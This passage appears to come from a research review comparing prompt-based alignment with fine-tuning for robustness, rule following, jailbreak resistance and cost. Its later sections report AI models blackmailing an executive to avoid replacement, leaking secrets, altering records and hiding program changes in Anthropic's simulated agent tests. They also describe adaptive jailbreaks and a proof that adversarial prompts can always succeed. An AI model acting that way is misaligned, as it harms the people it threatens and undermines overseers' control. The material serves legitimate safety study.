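People should then compare answers to new queries without knowing which prompt produced each one, with separate checks of factual accuracy, harmful answers and needless refusals. A model from another family could score the same answers. If its scores rose and the human ratings did not, the search would have exploited a bias that the judges share. The experiment would need about 800 comparisons with a clear preference to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one version 55% of the time. In the human test of URIAL, 71% of comparisons were ties, so the total needed could be nearer 2,700.

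The choice of target model would limit what the experiment could show. A base model often cannot follow an instruction to criticise an answer, which is the problem alignment is meant to solve. A fine-tuned model can, but it learned to do so partly from people. The experiment would therefore show how far a fine-tuned model can extend the human judgement it was trained on, but not whether it could do without that judgement.

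## When does alignment by prompt hold under pressure?

Most of the results so far come from single questions asked in good faith. In practice, users contradict the system prompt, hold long conversations and sometimes try to get round the rules, while developers add new rules and move to new models. Prompting works fairly well for a few clear rules, but prompts lose influence in long conversations and can fail badly when an agent's goal conflicts with a rule. Trained behaviour is more durable in some of these conditions, although determined attackers can get round it too.

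### When the user contradicts the system prompt

A system prompt is text near the start of a language model's input, and no program makes it override what the user writes later. As Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, models learn to give it priority through training, so they sometimes get this wrong. A base model has not had this training, so if a user tells it to ignore URIAL's or DRPO's instructions, it has no learned tendency to favour them over the user's. The measurements in this section all come from fine-tuned models, and base models would probably do worse.

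Researchers call the intended order of priority the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, the model provider's instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it precisely. Let $A_0$ be the set of all possible answers, and $S_i$ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions from source $i$, counting from the top. Write $A_i$ for the answers that remain acceptable after source $i$. Then

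$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

unless no answer belongs to both sets, in which case $A_i$ stays equal to $A_{i-1}$.

The model should follow a lower-priority source of instructions only where it is compatible with the higher ones. Taken literally, this rule can let the model ignore too much. Suppose a developer forbids medical diagnoses and a user asks for a diagnosis in French. No acceptable answer satisfies the whole request, so the model may ignore all of it, including the choice of language, whereas a sensible assistant would decline in French.

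*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on user requests that conflicted with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3% of cases and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. When there was no conflict, the average success rate was 96.6%, so the conflict caused most of the failures, rather than the difficulty of the task.

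The wording of the rule made a large difference. McCauley and colleagues wrote each rule in a plain version and a firmer one with an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. A third version added exact instructions for refusing, which the model had to follow to pass.

| Model | Plain rule | Firmer rule | Firmer rule with a set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
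| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Firmer prompt wording removed about two thirds of the failures without any training. An automatic search could look for such wording only if its test queries included some from users who contradict the rules. A DRPO run includes only about five hostile queries.

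Models follow some kinds of rule more reliably than others. They kept to limits on topics and opinions in 93.8% of conflicts, but obeyed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2%. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an assistant that helped people reflect. The assistant's behaviour changed in line with rules that anyone could check by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, but it did not follow rules about its disposition, such as not being too agreeable. Much of the advice in DRPO's prompts also concerns disposition, including the requests to be ethical and engaging, which may be one reason the optimised system prompts added so little to the effect of the examples.

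### Training a model to obey its prompt

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy more reliably. Each training task had a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a program that checked whether the answer obeyed it. A second model wrote user messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tested and revised them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-5-Mini for obeying the rule despite these messages.

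A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as failure. Without the tasks containing harmless requests, the trained model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Across 16 tests, the training raised the average rate of obeying the higher-priority instruction from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a written safety policy in the model's system prompt, the training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training examples did not cover dangerous requests, because no program could grade them reliably, so the model had learned to obey a policy more consistently rather than learning what the policy said. Everyday quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat dropping from 71% to 66%.

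Mu and colleagues got similar results on a smaller scale, using system prompts that people had written for real applications. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on good answers, then used DPO to train it to prefer answers that obeyed the prompt. The resulting model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training reasoning models to consider how the system prompt and the user's request relate before they answer.

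These results complicate the choice between prompts and training. A developer can change a policy in minutes by editing the prompt, but how well the model obeys the new policy depends on its earlier training. Prompting a well-trained model is therefore quite different from using a prompt to align a base model.

### When the rules multiply

Developers tend to add a rule each time something goes wrong. Mu and colleagues added 1 to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, say that" to the system prompt of an adventure game. No user tried to break the rules, yet the success rates of all the models they tested approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected averaged about five checkable rules.

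In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and up to 160 rules. The models had to write a short essay that followed rules such as starting with a given word, having a set number of paragraphs, and including or avoiding listed words. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
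| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

This measure is demanding because one slip counts as failure. A model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect essay only 1.7% of the time ($0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$). But the share of perfect essays fell more than this compounding predicts. Claude Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules implies that it obeyed each about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays should have been perfect with 40 rules, but only 24% were. Adding rules apparently makes the existing ones harder to follow.

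Models fail to follow prompted rules partly because the rules interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that limits the length of the whole answer, the number of sentences and the length of each sentence. A model can easily meet any one of these limits, but meeting all three takes planning. Models also seem to struggle with long lists of rules even when the rules are compatible.

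DRPO's limit of eight bullet points seems sensible because it keeps the prompt within the range that good models can handle, although one bullet point may contain several requests. Without such a limit, a search could add a useful rule in each round and still end up with a worse prompt. Fine-tuning removes the need to state every rule in the prompt, but none of these experiments fine-tuned a model on the same 80 rules, so they do not show whether it would do better.

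### Over a long conversation

URIAL's poor results on the follow-up questions in MT-Bench were an early sign that a prompt's influence can fade. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline over 50 turns, using instructions that real users had given to chatbots. A simulated user stated a rule, such as to avoid pronouns, in the first message and then asked about other things. A judge model checked every answer.

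Between the first turn and the last, the average accuracy of the 11 models fell by 26% with a single rule, by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user introduced the three rules one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the test, lost at most 12% with a single rule but 40% when the rules accumulated. These rules came from the user, so a model that gives special weight to its system prompt might do better with rules placed there.

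Accuracy returned to its original level when the user replaced an old rule with a new one, even late in the conversation, but then declined faster than before. The models could therefore still follow rules at that stage, and the main problem seems to have been distance from the instruction. A simple remedy is to repeat the instruction at the end of the prompt, which often brings compliance back to between 90% and 100%, according to the overview in *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

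Asking a model to keep track of the rules can make it follow them less well. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in conversations where users set rules and later changed or cancelled some of them. The model followed 88.7% of the current rules in its first answer and 65.3% in its eighth. It followed fewer when a system prompt told it to write out the current rules before each answer, because its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time. Software outside the model would have to keep the list instead.

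Forgetting is not the whole explanation either, since a model may be able to recite a rule it no longer follows. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o could still state all 12 facts it had to track after 140 turns, and a DeepSeek model could do so after 200. The conversations repeated some of those facts, which made the task easier.

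One possible cause of drift is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads. A 200-word prompt followed by 20 exchanges of 300 words each is about 3% of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested this explanation. But drift may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) models it as a random process that stays within limits, not as a steady decline.

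In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison of prompt and weights. They used system prompts to make seven fine-tuned models play characters such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000, and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The characters gradually faded, especially when the user asked for practical help, and the answers became more like those the same models gave without a character. All of the conversations fit within the models' context windows.

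Prompting models to play a character temporarily weakened their trained refusals of harmful requests. At first, they were more willing to answer these requests than the same models without a character, but they refused more as the conversation went on, until their refusal rate was close to normal.

That was fortunate, because these models were fairly safe by default. The same process could be harmful when a model's safety depends on its prompt. A base model has no trained assistant behaviour to return to, so if its alignment prompt loses influence, it may go back to producing any likely continuation of the text. This is an inference, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test base models or safety prompts, but it is a good reason to test an alignment prompt over dozens of turns before relying on it.

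### Why making bad behaviour rare is not enough

Hostile users are a harder test, because they choose their messages in order to make the model fail. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions some prompt will always succeed. They describe a model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

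$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component, which alignment may have made very small. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
2. The bad component behaves badly after any prompt. If behaviour has a score from −1 to 1, its average score is never above some negative number $\gamma$.
3. The two components remain distinguishable. Each further sentence from the bad component provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence $\beta$ that it came from there.

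It follows that for any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The length it needs, in sentences, is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The reasoning resembles the account by Genewein and colleagues, in which a prompt is evidence about which task the model faces. After $n$ sentences that fit the bad component better, the odds in its favour are roughly

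$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}$$

With an invented value of $\beta = 1$, a bad component that starts with a weight of one in a thousand reaches 90% after about 9 sentences, and one that starts at one in a million reaches it after about 16. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about seven sentences because the number needed grows with the logarithm of rarity.

The theorem applies to both training and prompting. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it lowers $\alpha$ but leaves it above zero. An alignment prompt supplies evidence for the good component, which hostile text has to outweigh. Wolf and colleagues show that the length of hostile text needed grows at most in proportion to the length of the alignment prompt, so a fixed prompt gives only limited protection.

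The theorem's assumptions are strong. Real models may not divide neatly into good and bad components, and a component that no prompt can improve is an extreme case. The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone can find it. Developers can still limit message length, watch for suspicious messages or check the answers. But the theorem does show that a low rate of bad behaviour on ordinary queries doesn't guarantee safety against hostile ones.

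### Defences against hostile users

Prompts can do well on standard safety tests, as URIAL's did with Llama-2-7B. Some researchers have optimised text specifically to defend against attacks. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) reports that adding a short optimised text cut the success rate of attacks on JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama 2.

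Such figures depend on the attackers not adapting to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and these attackers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. They included methods based on prompts, training and filtering, so the result does not favour one approach. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that any of these methods is robust.

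To test their trained model against attackers who could adapt, Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to try to make it break its rules, with a bonus for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% with the trained version, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

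Long conversations can weaken behaviour trained into the weights as well as behaviour that depends on a prompt, at least when the user pushes against it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed some conversations for about 100 turns. Every tested model that initially refused a harmful request became substantially more likely to comply as a hostile user persisted.

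Another option is to check the answer while the model is writing it. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, had the model stop every 32 tokens and assess whether its text so far was harmful. If it was, the software went back to the last safe point and tried again. This cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 77.5% to 5.9%, and on the base model from 89.7% to 5.6%. With the checks, the base model resisted these attacks about as well as the fine-tuned one, so it could evidently recognise harmful text without safety training. But the method requires extra computation for every answer, and a fixed prompt doesn't include such checks.

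### How safety training fails

The small gap between 77.5% and 89.7% shows that a model with safety training can still be easy to attack. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which helps explain why. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If something makes the model begin differently, the training has much less influence on what it writes next.

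This fits the token-by-token comparison by Lin and colleagues, and it helps explain why prompts can do well on ordinary safety tests. If safety training mainly gets the model to start its response correctly, a good example of a refusal in the prompt may do the same. But neither has much effect after the opening. Qi and colleagues made models harder to attack by also training them to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. A prompt might encourage the same recovery, but developers would have to test this.

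Further training can also remove safety behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models refuse fewer harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service may therefore make it less safe by accident.

An alignment prompt is easier to remove than safety training, because whoever runs the model can leave it out. This matters most for models with downloadable weights. A company that offers a model only through its own service can add the prompt to every query, but it can't do so once other people run the model on their own computers. Safety training remains in the weights when people download them, although someone with the necessary skill can undo it.

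### When an agent's goal conflicts with a rule

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models as agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. The models could read emails and send messages in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model learned that the company was about to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. Many models used the affair to blackmail the executive.

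Anthropic then added explicit prohibitions to the instructions. The Decoder quotes one of them as "Do not jeopardize human safety". According to AlgeriaTech News, the prohibitions lowered Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking company secrets in another scenario from 96% to 75%. A developer who read such clear prohibitions in the prompt would probably have expected much lower rates.

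The situations were artificial, and Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. But Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test, so the simulations may not have exaggerated the risk. The prohibitions were written by hand, and an optimised prompt might have worked better. A search like DRPO's would not have found one, because it scores answers to single questions and never gives the model a goal that conflicts with a rule.

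Training later did much better. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour in these tests to zero. The conversations involved no agents or company emails, so what Claude learned carried over to a different kind of situation. In independent tests of several scenarios in 2026, recent OpenAI and Anthropic models hardly ever misbehaved, whatever instructions they received, while DeepSeek V3.2 often did so even with safety instructions.

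Prompts can help where safety training falls short. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail despite its safety training, and adding prohibitions to its prompt improved its behaviour. The type of training evidently matters a great deal. An agent that behaves well in the original scenarios can still go wrong in other ways. In a later set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or tried to steer a human colleague.

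### When the model changes

A developer can copy a prompt to a new model in seconds, but the prompt may not work as well there. The results for GEPA and RLPE showed that a transferred prompt can keep most of its benefit or do slight harm.

Changes to a system prompt can have unpredictable effects, and wording or placement chosen for one model can be a poor choice for another. Compared with the firmer rule alone, telling the model exactly how to refuse raised Qwen 3 235B's score on IH-Benchmark by 11 points and lowered DeepSeek V3.1's by 47. Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and reduced it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash.

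Even a new version of the same model can change how well a prompt works. Guo and colleagues tested several common additions, such as repeating the system's rule after the user's message. Some made the original GPT-5-Mini more reliable with little loss of ability. After the hierarchy training, the same additions helped less and reduced the model's ability more, and some made it less reliable. So a developer who keeps an old prompt after an upgrade might be keeping instructions that make the new model worse.

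Changes to the weights do not transfer between unrelated models, so the developer has to repeat the training, though the data may still be usable. A prompt at least gives a starting point that is easy to test and revise.

### Readable rules and false confidence

People can read prompts, which is an advantage, but Krishnan and colleagues, who compiled preference pairs into system prompts, warn that a reader may treat a written rule as a guarantee even though the model follows it only some of the time. They are especially concerned about uses such as psychotherapy and crisis support, where partly following a rule could be worse than not having it. The blackmail results show how far a model's behaviour can depart from a written rule.

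When a prompt is optimised on a small sample, the biases of the people who wrote the sample can become explicit rules. If the sample's 20 preference pairs favour one culture's idea of good advice, the prompt will apply that idea to every user. Someone reading the prompt might notice such a rule more easily than a bias in the model's weights, but only if the rule makes the assumption obvious.

Krishnan and colleagues argue that rules in plain text are structurally easier for hostile users to override than constraints in the weights. This is plausible, since the rules and the hostile message are both text in the same input. But they did not measure it, because their experiments compared a prompt with DPO only on ordinary queries. A fair test would give the same adaptive attackers the same number of attempts against the prompted model and the DPO-trained model.

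The table compares the two approaches under each condition. "Training" here means training aimed at the behaviour in question, since general fine-tuning may not help.

| Condition | Alignment prompt | Training | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user contradicts a rule | Usually works on good fine-tuned models, and firmer wording helps | Makes models obey the prompt more reliably | Strong for fine-tuned models, weak for base models |
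| There are many rules | Works for about ten, but models rarely obey all of 40 or more | Does not require every rule in the input | Strong for the decline with prompts, but no direct comparison |
| The conversation is long | Influence fades, though repeating the rule often restores it | Default behaviour tends to return when a prompted role fades | Moderate, since most tests used style rules or fictional characters |
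| Users are hostile | Can stop known attacks but is weak against attackers who adapt | Reduces successful attacks but does not eliminate them | Strong that both can fail, weak on which fails more often |
| An agent's goal conflicts with a rule | Reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% in one model | Reduced misbehaviour to zero in the same family of tests | Moderate, from simulations only |
| The developer changes models | Easy to copy, but the effect may shrink or reverse | Must be repeated on the new model | Moderate for prompts, and clear for weights |
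| Someone else runs the model | They can leave the prompt out | They can undo it with further training | Strong for both |

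## What does each approach cost, and can they be combined?

Searching for a prompt is cheap, but the model has to process the finished prompt with every query. Fine-tuning costs more upfront but doesn't lengthen the queries, so it can save money for a busy service but usually not for a small one. Developers can also combine the two, either by training the model to reproduce a prompt's effect without the prompt or by alternating between optimising the prompt and the weights.

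### A million queries a day

A 300-word system prompt is about 400 tokens long, so it adds 400 million input tokens a day to a service that answers a million queries a day. With prompt caching, providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and stored. The table uses prices for three Claude models.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cached price | Daily cost of the prompt | Daily cost with caching |
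|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $400 | $40 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $1,600 | $80 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $4,000 | $100 |

Anthropic lists both prices for Haiku. The full prices for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 follow from their cached prices, which Anthropic says are 5% and 2.5% of the full price. Storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the full price, but this adds little at 12 queries a second because the service reuses the stored copy so often. Providers usually set a minimum length for caching, often 1,000 tokens or more, so a 400-token prompt may qualify only as part of a longer fixed text.

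DRPO's prompts are harder to cache because the two in-context examples depend on the query. Sixteen examples make 120 possible pairs. At a million queries a day, each pair would come up about every ten seconds on average, often enough to keep it in the cache. At a thousand queries a day, it would come up about every three hours, and the service would pay full price for the examples nearly every time.

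A prompt can add more to the bill by making answers longer than by its own length. Hua and colleagues found that Mistral's answers were 18% longer with their restyled examples than with URIAL's. Haiku's output costs $5 per million tokens, so if a 300-token answer grew by 18%, the extra 54 tokens would cost $270 a day at a million answers a day. That is nearly seven times the cost of reading the cached prompt. Fine-tuning can lengthen answers too, so a fair comparison has to measure answer length under both methods.

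### When training pays for itself

The search itself costs little. At an assumed 10 cents a call, DRPO's 556 calls would come to about $56.

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) report the computing time for both approaches on the same tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train small adapters for two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Training took 18.7 hours on average on two H100 processors, while a prompt search took 1.4 hours on one. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor per hour, training costs about $112 and the search about $4.

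Let $F$ be the full one-off cost of fine-tuning, including data and staff time, and $S$ the cost of the prompt search. Let $n$ be the number of queries a day, $L$ the length of the prompt in tokens, $p$ the price per token, and $h$ any extra daily cost of hosting a tuned model. Fine-tuning then pays for itself after this many days:

$$\frac{F - S}{nLp - h}$$

If hosting costs more than the prompt does, it never pays for itself. The table assumes no extra hosting cost and uses Haiku's prices.

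| Extra one-off cost of training | A million queries a day, no caching | A million queries a day, with caching | A thousand queries a day, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 250 days |
| $1,000 | 2.5 days | 25 days | 7 years |
| $10,000 | 25 days | 250 days | 68 years |

These figures combine the price of a closed model with training costs for small open ones, so they illustrate how the quantities interact and are not a price quote. Traffic and caching matter most. Processor time may be a small part of $F$, since 1,000 preference labels at $1 each would cost about nine times as much as the $112 of computing. Hosting alone can make fine-tuning more expensive than prompting, since one dedicated processor at $3 an hour costs $72 a day, more than the $40 for the cached prompt. A developer who already runs an open model avoids most of that extra cost.

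Frequent rule changes are another reason to optimise the prompt instead of fine-tuning. If training costs an extra $1,000 and the rules change every month, the developer barely recovers the money before having to train again.

A search can also reduce $L$. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts, which contain only instructions, were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that also inserts examples. Singla and colleagues suggest compressing DRPO's prompts after the search.

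### Speed, access and audit

Access to a model can determine which approach is possible, whatever the cost. Anyone who can send a system prompt to a closed model can optimise that prompt, as the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Mini showed. Changing the weights requires either a copy of them or a fine-tuning service from the provider, which decides what models and methods to offer. According to Krishnan and colleagues, the practical difference is that prompt compilation requires access to capable models through an online service, while DPO requires a GPU.

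A developer can correct a prompt within minutes of discovering a mistake. If users start asking for different things, the developer can rerun the prompt search without retraining the model. Both changes need testing, but they are easy to reverse because the old prompt still works with the same weights.

Prompts are easier to audit too. A reviewer can compare two versions line by line, notice the advice about authorial intent in DRPO's prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and delete it. Two versions of a model's weights may differ in billions of numbers, so the reviewer has to examine the training data and test the model's behaviour. But a prompt only records what the developer asked for, and a reviewer who reads a clear rule may wrongly assume that the model follows it.

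### Training a prompt into the weights

A developer can keep much of a prompt's benefit without sending the prompt with every query. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied prompting as a simple way to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They also introduced context distillation, which trains a student model that doesn't see the prompt to behave like a teacher model that does.

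If $c$ is the prompt and $x$ the query, the original method minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, and $D_{KL}$ again measures how far apart their probabilities are. The teacher writes the training answers, so this needs no preference labels. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they removed their sixteen principles and fine-tuned LLaMA on the answers it had given with them. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the idea to reasoning. They had a model work through addition problems step by step, then trained it to give the answers directly.

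The student in these methods practises on the teacher's answers, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the practice answers instead. The teacher then reads the prompt, the query and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. The loss is

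$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y$ is an answer the student wrote without the prompt, $|y|$ is its length, and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$.

Suppose the query is a request for help with a burglary and there are only two possible opening words. With the prompt, the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. Without it, the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at that position is

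$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36$$

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the loss falls to about 0.01. The student then usually starts with "Sorry", even without the prompt.

Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts that an automatic search had optimised for two tasks. One was answering medical multiple-choice questions. The other, labelled "safety", was deciding whether a statement was hateful or otherwise broke safety standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

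| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Original distillation | Student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

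Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt itself every time, probably because the student also trains on queries from the same task. Ye and colleagues give this explanation for similar results in maths and games. Training took only 50 steps of 128 queries each. But these are classification and exam tasks, so the results don't show whether distillation would preserve a general assistant's manner or its refusals of dangerous requests.

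Distillation can also help when copying a prompt between models fails. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3 8B write general lessons from maths problems it had attempted. Smaller Qwen models did worse with these lessons in their prompts, but improved through distillation. They wrote answers without the lessons, and training moved their next-token probabilities for those answers towards those of Qwen3 8B, which had the lessons in its prompt.

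However, the teacher should stay fixed. Ye and colleagues got 53.9% accuracy on a puzzle game with a fixed teacher, but only 18.8% when they updated the teacher along with the student.

Someone who distils a prompt might leave the old text in place as a precaution, but this can backfire. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested 14 combinations of model and task and found that restoring the prompt after distillation lowered accuracy in 8 of them. The loss controls only how the student behaves without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. They added a second term to keep the two alike:

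$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the term, and each update treats the answer without the prompt as fixed. On average, this reduced by 7.2 percentage points the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was restored.

Singla and colleagues expect that DRPO could produce data for fine-tuning, but left this to future work. Distilling a DRPO prompt into the model's weights would need no new preference labels, and the model would no longer have to process the prompt with each query. But it would make the prompt's mistakes harder to find and correct.

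### Optimising prompts and weights in turn

The simplest combination is to optimise a prompt for an already fine-tuned model. DRPO improved all four fine-tuned models it was applied to. A developer can also optimise both the prompt and the model's weights for the same task.

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, call their version BetterTogether. It has three steps:

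1. The model attempts training questions, and a search selects successful attempts to use as examples in the prompt.
2. With this better prompt, the model attempts the questions again, and the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. The search optimises the prompt again for the new weights.

The second step pairs the successful attempts with the plain prompt, not the optimised one, so it is also a kind of context distillation.

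For Mistral 7B on questions that require several articles, accuracy was 17.2% at the start, 33.8% after optimising only the prompt, 22.9% after training only the weights and 37.6% after all three steps. Across three models and three tasks, some combination of prompt and weight optimisation did best in seven of the nine cases. Both exceptions involved Llama 3 8B, the strongest of the models. In five of the seven cases, the combination won by 1.5 points or less, and no single order of prompt and weight optimisation was consistently best.

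Fine-tuning can also erase the gains from optimising a prompt. Optimising Llama 3 8B's prompt for classifying iris flowers raised accuracy from 48.0% to 79.3%. Fine-tuning the model then lowered accuracy to 44.0%, and optimising the prompt again restored it to 79.3%.

Ziems and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning step with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA's developers used for comparison. They optimised the prompts first, then kept them fixed while training the weights. The tasks were sorting bank customers' messages, answering queries without leaking private details, and finding evidence for claims. These are the average scores.

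| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt that asks for reasoning | 64.7 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| Optimised prompt only | 68.9 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Trained weights only | 69.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Optimised prompt, then trained weights | 72.8 | 73.9 | 73.4 |

The prompt search achieved about three quarters of the improvement from training with less than 4% of the processor time. Combining the two gained 7.1 points, most of the 8.6-point sum of their separate gains, so prompts and training mostly improved different things. The combination scored highest in four of the six pairs of model and task, tied in one and lost to training alone in one.

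Optimising the prompt first probably helps because reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, and a better prompt produces more of them. When Llama searched for evidence, training alone raised its score only from 59.5 to 60.2. The optimised prompt raised it to 63.4, and training from there raised it to 68.3. But these tasks all had a usable score, so the experiments don't show whether the combination would work as well for open conversation, where the score comes from a judge's opinion.

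### What leading developers do

Leading developers train their models using written principles and also give them system prompts in their products. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. It also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which supply the current date, product information, and guidance on style and conduct. Those prompts do not apply to services that customers build on Claude, so any behaviour Anthropic wants in every service has to come mainly from training.

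OpenAI's Model Spec similarly sets out how its models should behave, including its version of the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI trains models to follow these principles, and developers then add system prompts for their own applications. How well a prompt works depends partly on that training. For example, GPT-5-Mini followed a written safety policy much more reliably after Guo and colleagues trained it to follow the hierarchy.
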